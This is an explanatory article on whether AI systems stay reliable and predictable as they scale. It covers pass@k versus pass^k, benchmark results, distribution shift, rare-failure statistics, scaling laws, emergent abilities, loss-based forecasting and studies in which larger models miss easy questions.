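# Whether AI systems stay reliable and predictable as they are scaled up

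## What it means to scale an AI system, and what "reliable" and "predictable" mean

Scaling an AI system means making it larger or expanding its use. Developers train larger models on more data, companies give those models longer tasks, and a product grows from a few thousand users to hundreds of millions. A system stays reliable as it grows if it still does its job every time, and predictable if people can tell beforehand where it will fail. Developers mostly publish average scores, which don't measure either property very well.

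A test from November 2026 illustrates the gap between answering a question correctly once and doing so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 questions to 18 language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The questions are easy for most people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The Google researchers had also grouped the questions into families of four close variants, and they calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four attempts each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

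Small differences between models on a single attempt became large over repeated attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one attempt and by 29.4 points on sixteen. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

At least one model had already failed each question while the researchers were writing the test, so failures are more common on this test than on easy questions in general. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions (one per family) correctly, but each rater saw a question only once, so nobody knows how a person would do over sixteen attempts.

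### What grows

Four different things can grow, and a good record under one kind of growth is fairly weak evidence about the others.

One way to scale an AI system is to enlarge the model itself. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares size, data and training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because increasing all three together improves the model, while a shortage of any one limits the gain.

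Tasks can get longer, for example from one that takes a skilled person two minutes to one that takes a full day. This matters mostly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using tools. Few benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems) isolate length as a cause of failure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) is an exception, and compares how success on repeated attempts falls across groups of tasks of different lengths.

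The environment can get more complex. An environment is everything the system acts on and receives information from, such as a road network, a website or a company's files. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent as a customer-service representative who has to change a database while following company policy, with a second language model playing the customer. It has two simulated settings, an online shop and an airline, and the airline has more intricate rules, on baggage, payment and cancellation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. The airline's greater complexity probably explains some of that gap, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that later checking found errors in 24 of the 50 airline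 tasks, including wrong answer keys, which can lower an agent's score however simple the rules are.

Finally, deployment can grow in volume, with more requests of the same sort, or in variety, with new kinds of users, languages, cities or weather. Both usually grow at once as a product spreads, so they are easy to confuse. More volume brings out rare failures that the system had all along, whereas more variety can bring failures that would never have happened in the old conditions.

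Companies often release a larger model, give it longer tasks and open it to more people within the same few months. When something goes wrong, it is hard to tell which of these changes caused it.

### Reliable versus accurate

Engineers defined reliability long before language models existed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international standard's definition, in which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. The same standard defines accuracy more narrowly, as closeness to the true values.

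Applying the engineers' definition to an AI agent is harder than it sounds. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, it presupposes that people agree on what counts as a failure, know what mix of demands the system will face, and can state the conditions under which the guarantee holds. None of that is settled for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it may run into web pages and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. A workable substitute is to call an AI system reliable if it does what is required every time, across repeated attempts and ordinary changes in conditions. (Rabanser and colleagues split this into twelve separate metrics.)

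An average success rate can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it has only about a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

- The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Researchers write this as pass@5.
- The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Researchers write this as pass^5.

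If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each of *k* attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches zero for the same agent. Which one matters depends on the job. A programmer with good automated tests can generate five versions of a function and keep whichever passes, so pass@5 fairly describes what the programmer gets. An airline can't give a customer five answers and keep the right one, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for that kind of work.

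The 33% depends on the agent having the same 80% chance on every task. An agent with the same average could instead solve a fixed 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail the remaining 20:

| Agent | Average accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of success on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves the same 80 tasks of 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish these two agents. Most people would rather work with the second, because once they know which 20 tasks it fails, they can avoid giving it those tasks. Real systems fall somewhere between the two. GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench when it had to succeed once, but only about 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So GPT-4o must have completed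 a good number of the tasks nearly every time and others only rarely.

If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. This simpler method overestimates pass^k on average, because in a small sample a success rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

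A reasonable objection to treating reliability as a separate property is that a perfectly accurate agent is automatically reliable, so developers could simply keep raising accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy but argue that it has little practical force below that, where equally accurate agents can still behave very differently. Kelly and colleagues' results give the objection somewhat more weight, at least for easy questions. They compared how often a model solves a family of questions at least once with how often it gets all sixteen attempts right. The gap was 80.1 points for the weakest model and 7.6 points for the strongest. Reliability rose with accuracy there, though even the strongest model solved some families only part of the time.

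How much unpredictable failures matter depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its jobs can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output. If the output takes effect without review, nobody catches those failures.

### Three senses of "predictable"

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety. These outcomes range from a chatbot's answer to a single question to the state of the whole field several years from now, and the term "predictability" has at least three different meanings.

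Training a leading model is extremely expensive, so developers want to use smaller models to forecast roughly how a larger one will perform before they pay for it. Ganguli and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and compute, but particular skills can appear abruptly. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on any given day.

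Users, by contrast, want to know which tasks an existing system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of trips. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger can check a map or look out of the window before deciding whether to go. For two of the others, no simple rule connects the conditions to the outcome, and the passenger knows only the 62.5% average. A cautious person could therefore use only some of these cars.

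A system can also warn of likely failures by reporting how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated when it matches the actual rate of success, so that tasks marked "80% sure" succeed about 80% of the time. Calibration isn't sufficient, because an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help identify the failures.

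The remaining sense is consistency, which means behaving the same way when a task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical airline agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. Real agents vary like this partly because language models normally choose each word with some randomness. Turning the randomness off doesn't entirely remove the variation, because tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the server is, can still change the output.

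A system can be predictable in one of these senses and not in another. For example, we can predict that about half of 10,000 coin flips will be heads without being able to predict the next flip. A calculator that gets every sum containing a 7 wrong is a bad calculator, even though it is consistent and its failures are easy to predict once someone spots the pattern.

### When conditions change

All of these measurements describe a system under test conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, someone who learned to drive over a dry summer experiences it on the first icy morning, when they have to use the same skills on a different road surface.

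*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which such shifts arise naturally, for example when a program trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals has to read slides from another. In another dataset, a program labels land use in satellite photographs. Although its training data included both regions, its accuracy was 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, a difference that an overall average would mostly have hidden.

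Some changes of setting do no appreciable harm. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance, but they also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including changes of location in object recognition for self-driving cars. People mostly have to measure whether a particular shift hurts a particular system.

### Rates and counts

Even if conditions never change, a failure that is rare in testing can become a regular event when a system is used more. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If people then use the system 100 million times, it will fail about 100 times, even though its failure rate is the same as it was during testing.

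The rate and number of failures can move in opposite directions. If a developer cuts the failure rate to a tenth while use grows a hundredfold, there are ten times as many failures. Similarly, the number of robotaxi incidents can rise while the rate per mile falls. Someone choosing between two products should care about the rate, but a regulator or hospital that has to deal with the consequences will also care about the number, particularly if each failure is serious.

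If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, but the result doesn't support a stronger claim. This is because a system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing every trial without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule to set an upper limit on the estimated risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

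For the 10,000 clean tests above, the cap is 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that would allow as many as 30,000 failures. Only 100 actually occur, but the test result is consistent with either number. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests. The tests would have to be independent, so thousands of near-copies of one question would count for much less than thousands of different questions. They would also have to resemble real use, and distribution shift tends to make them resemble it less.

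Measuring rare and serious failures takes an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that self-driving cars match that rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles in the best case, where no one dies. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles over some 400 years, and the distance increases as the cars get safer.

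## Forecasting a large language model from smaller ones

Developers forecast how a very large language model will turn out by training a series of much smaller models, measuring how they improve with size, and extending the trend. This works very well for loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It works much less well for what the new model will be able to do, which is what most people want to know.

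### Loss and the power law

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability of "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token in a large body of text.

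If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, that token contributes 0.69 to the average. At 10% it contributes 2.30, and at 100% it contributes nothing. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was about 47%. The text should be new to the model, because a model can do well on familiar text by having memorised it.

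When developers increase compute, and increase model size and data along with it, loss tends to fall along a curve with a simple formula, called a scaling law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the resulting loss. The constant c is the loss that remains however much compute is used, since many different words could follow "I really like". The constant a scales the other term, which shrinks as compute grows because the exponent b is negative.

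Suppose a developer trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.40. The next lowered it by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. Under this formula the ratio stays the same at every tenfold step, so the developer can keep multiplying by 0.8:

| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above | Source |
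|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | | Measured |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.40 | Measured |
| 100 | 2.28 | 0.32 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 0.26 | Forecast |
| 10,000 | 1.82 | 0.20 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.66 | 0.16 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.52 | 0.13 | Forecast |

The drops get smaller, and the curve flattens towards a floor of 1.00. (In the formula, a is 2, b is about −0.097 and c is 1.) The last row is a forecast for a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest one the developer has trained.

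Small measurement errors matter a lot when the forecast extends that far. If the third loss had been 2.30 instead of 2.28, the ratio would be 0.75 and the forecast for the last row would be 1.68 instead of 1.52. Developers therefore fit the curve to many runs rather than just three. They also have to keep the data and the training method the same throughout, because each combination of data and method follows its own scaling law.

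Ganguli and colleagues describe only tiny deviations between real measurements and the formula across dozens of training runs that span several orders of magnitude of compute. They argue that this close fit changed how companies build models, since a developer can work out what a given improvement in loss will cost and decide whether it is worth the money.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known use of this method is OpenAI's work on GPT-4, its largest model at the time. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI staff made for the model before they could measure the result.

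One was a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The staff fitted the formula above to small models trained in the same way, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from it. The prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the small models had used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4. This almost certainly means that the largest of them used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Read literally, the phrase could include models nearly as large as GPT-4, but OpenAI's summary of the work says the forecasts were based on models with no more than a thousandth of its compute.

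The other forecast was of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automated tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI assumed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, would shrink as a power of compute. For example, suppose a small model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, which gives a negative logarithm of 2.30. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that number by two thirds, the pass rate rises to 22%, then 36%, then 51%. OpenAI made the forecast from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded it before GPT-4 finished training.

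The coding forecast was also accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. This is a slight concern because users would feel safest relying on the model for the easiest problems.

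A more important restriction is that the method works only for problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore forecast how much GPT-4 would improve on problems that smaller models already solved occasionally, and could not have used the method for problems that they all failed every time. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on tasks where larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

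Outsiders can't check either forecast, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli and colleagues described sudden jumps in ability, including one in adding three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Someone who had results from only the smaller models would have seen a flat line near zero.

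Gopher, a model from Google DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

Loss can still fall smoothly, they explain, because any one task makes up a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that scaling up a model lowers its loss on those tokens from 3.0 to 0.1. The model has gone from very bad to very good at arithmetic, but its overall loss has fallen by only about 0.0003, which is too little to notice on a chart.

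Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size and then climbs well above it. They collected dozens of cases from earlier work, including these:

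| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully when a common belief is false | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
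| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

More scale turned out to be enough to improve results on the test in the last row, Word in Context, though people had drawn the wrong conclusion from an earlier flat line. Even at its full size, GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, made a large jump between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

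A developer can't predict whether the next model will have an ability just from knowing that the ability is emergent. Arithmetic appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, but in Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion. Fine-tuning on written instructions, a short extra round of training, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped models of around 100 billion. Another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different design. Wei and colleagues say that better data or training can lower the size at which an ability appears.

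### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Most of the arithmetic tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, and that a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right:

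| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |

Each chance in the last column is the value in the first column raised to the tenth power. A model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 95% will appear to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task all at once.

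Short tests make weak abilities harder to detect. A model that gets 0.1% of whole answers right has only about a 9% chance of getting any right on a 100-question test. A researcher would probably record a zero and conclude that the ability was absent.

To test the idea, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave multiplication and addition problems to models from the GPT-3 family and rescored the same answers by how many digits would need correcting. The sharp jump became a fairly smooth improvement. With many more test questions, the smaller models also scored above zero on the strict measure. The team then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported cases. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all or nothing on multiple-choice questions. The team also produced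 apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where no one had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had considered a version of this argument a year earlier and thought it was incomplete. They measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still near random, so they agreed that a strict score can hide progress. But they pointed out that many emergent tasks only require choosing between a few options, with no long answer in which small errors could multiply. They also couldn't predict from the falling loss at what model size the score would start to rise.

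Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by their loss instead of their size or compute. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a given task, whatever combination of size and data had produced it. On some tasks, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The same pattern appeared on the multiple-choice exams when they used measures that give credit for putting more probability on the correct answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it there.

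The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The scoring argument is convincing for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but Du, Zeng and colleagues' thresholds suggest that it is only part of the explanation for exams. A threshold in loss would be useful for forecasting because loss is what developers can predict, but someone has to train a model past the threshold to locate it. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't carry over to another company's models, because loss depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens.

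The jumps also matter in practice, even where strict scoring causes them. A bank can't use an account number with nine out of ten digits correct. If a model goes from getting 0.1% of answers completely right to 60%, its usefulness has jumped, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. The scoring argument suggests that researchers might be able to predict such a jump by tracking a smoother quantity in smaller models and working out when the strict score will rise sharply.

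### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried a similar forecast without training any models. They collected the benchmark scores of roughly a hundred existing public models and found that a few underlying numbers summarised most of the differences between them. Within each family of models, those numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. They then used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating those numbers to success on a harder task, and checked whether stronger models fell on the curve.

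They mostly did. Several tasks that others had described as emergent followed a smooth curve that could be estimated from the weaker models alone, and GPT-4's performance as an agent was in line with its scores on simpler tests. This is good evidence against the view that such abilities appear unpredictably. But the method requires some weaker models whose scores have begun to rise from the flat part of the curve. It also requires a rough estimate of the new model's scores on the simpler tests, which a developer who hasn't trained the model yet must forecast too.

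In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice exam scores to the format's wrong answers. Scaling laws can be used to predict a good deal about how the probability of the correct answer will grow, but the score depends on whether that answer has more probability than each of the specific wrong ones.

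For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong option 5%, with the rest spread over other text. A larger model might give them 20% and 25%. The correct option's probability has doubled, which is an improvement by the measure that scaling laws track, but the larger model now gets the question wrong. To forecast the exam score, a developer would have to predict how the probability of every wrong option on every question changes with scale.

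In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed other researchers' data on 46 tasks to see how often task performance can be predicted from loss. On 39% of the tasks, performance improved linearly as loss fell, after a standard transformation of the scores. On the others, it stayed flat, jumped, moved up and down, got worse, or was too noisy to show any trend. Ordinary choices in experimental setup could also change the result. For instance, measuring loss on a different body of text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better for the same task.

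The 39% is not a general success rate for forecasts, because the models in that data were small by current standards. Small models score near chance on many tasks, so some of the tasks with no visible trend might have followed a clean curve at larger scales. Developers still face this difficulty, since small models are all they can forecast from before a large run. OpenAI's coding forecast avoided it by covering a skill for which small models already gave usable signals and leaving out the problems for which they didn't.

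Giving a model more attempts is one way to get a usable signal from tasks that it rarely solves. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on one attempt, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) builds on this. Its starting point is the law that OpenAI used for HumanEval, with an added floor and with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, in place of the pass rate:

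−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/Cᵅ

Each value of k has its own constants, and changing k changes how predictable the curve is. In tests on school maths problems, the fit was tighter when the researchers entered parameter count and training data size separately instead of combining them into a single compute figure. But fitting a curve to existing models is easier than correctly forecasting the performance of one that hasn't been built. A forecast of pass@k also doesn't give a forecast of pass^k, which matters more for reliability.

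### Where forecasting stood in late 2026

Most public forecasts now extend the trend in benchmark scores by release date instead of by compute, because few outsiders know how much compute a leading model used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

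That straight line began when the previous one broke. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers produce them with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Models without this training had been improving by 6 points a year. Extrapolating that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 would have given a best score of about 142 in June 2026. The actual best score was 162, for Claude Fable 5.

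Epoch AI has looked for such breaks more systematically. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models. A separate Epoch AI analysis dated the index's change of pace to April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning model came out, and noted a similar but later change in the length of tasks that agents can complete. The researchers could identify these breaks once there were enough later models to compare. I know of no comparable success in predicting one.

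In November 2026 the trend was again too low. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and the previous record was 169. Adding 14 points a year to Claude Fable 5's score gives about 168 for that date, so the new model was around 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead of it. Some of that gap could be noise. The 90% uncertainty range for a single model is often about 3 points either way, and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes changes that Epoch AI made to get better-justified ranges. One model above the trend also isn't enough to establish a new slope.

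Even a perfect forecast of the index would not fully predict how well a model does real work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal scores on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on these tasks.

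Loss returned to public view the same month, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements for its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure that companies could use to set safety limits. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

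When a model will reach a loss of 0.70 depends on which trend one extends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take around five months at the newer pace and nearly three years at the older one. Both lines track loss by date, not by compute, so the break doesn't mean that the scaling law failed. OpenAI may have used more compute, found a better recipe, or both, and the dates alone don't show which.

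There are also some doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. That seems right, at least for the abilities people care most about, and OpenAI doesn't name any abilities in its own expectation for the range below 0.70.

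Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the later improvement happens. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures from Kaplan's article, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

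| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points, which is over a year's progress at the recent pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses and score 130, 133 and 140. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that models with equal loss perform equally well, but these scores show that the finding applies to models straight after pretraining and no longer to the products that companies release.

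Compute also predicts capabilities less well than it used to. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A scaling law applies to a fixed training recipe, and developers now change the recipe with almost every model. They can still train small models with a new recipe and use the results to forecast a large model's loss before training it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Outsiders have much less information, only the previous model and perhaps a guess at the next one's compute.

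Kaplan also worries about what would happen if companies agreed to a limit on loss. A company could shift its loss by changing its mix of training data or the test format, and a limit might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks could be more dangerous. Kaplan would track several things together, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

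## Larger language models that still miss easy questions

Users can't tell from a forecast of a model's average score which questions it will get wrong. With people, we can usually guess this from how hard a question is. Someone who can add two 50-digit numbers won't have trouble with 3,913 plus 92, so nobody bothers to check the small sum. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models to see whether users can predict their mistakes the same way. The models made more mistakes on questions that people find hard, but almost no questions were so easy that a user could safely skip checking the answers.

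### Difficulty as people see it

Ten of the models were OpenAI's, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4. Another ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were from BLOOM, a family built by an open scientific project. Some were raw models, trained only to predict text. Others had received further training to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers. LLaMA and BLOOM include several models in both versions, which helped the researchers separate the effect of size from that of the later training.

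They gave the models five kinds of task and looked for a simple measure of difficulty in each:

| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within some distance of another city | How obscure the other city is |
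| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own ratings |
| Transformations | Rework a text, for example by shortening an agenda | Length of the texts and amount of change |

To choose these measures, the researchers asked online participants how hard various questions were and kept the measures that best matched the replies. They then converted each one to a scale from 0 to 100, which represents the percentage of people that participants would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" scores 50, and "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97. (The answers are "fee", "quoting" and "acknowledgements".)

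The researchers asked the models each question in 15 phrasings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. They sorted these into correct, wrong and "avoidant". An avoidant response might be a refusal, an evasion, or text that doesn't answer the question.

### Better at hard questions, and wrong more often

Larger models and those with more instruction training answered more questions correctly, but mostly improved on harder ones. GPT-4 beat its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. The main exception to this pattern of missing easy questions was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

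This kind of progress can make a model harder to use safely. Suppose an old model gets 90% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones right, and a new model gets 92% and 60%. Users of the old model soon learn not to ask it hard questions. The new model is clearly better, but its users will ask both kinds and have to check all the answers.

Wrong answers also replaced avoidant ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this by calculating what share of the responses that weren't correct were wrong rather than avoidant. For example, if a model answers 20 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, the share is 20/80, or 25%. If its successor answers 50 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong, the share rises to 90%, even though the successor answers more questions correctly.

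Among the raw models, this share rose strongly with size. Instruction training reduced avoidance much further, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. The models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, which a cautious person would do. The researchers suspect that developers caused some of this by penalising hedged answers.

However, most of the older models' avoidant responses were unusable text rather than cautious refusals. These responses were still safer in one respect, because a user could see at once that there was no answer, while a wrong answer from a newer model usually looked plausible.

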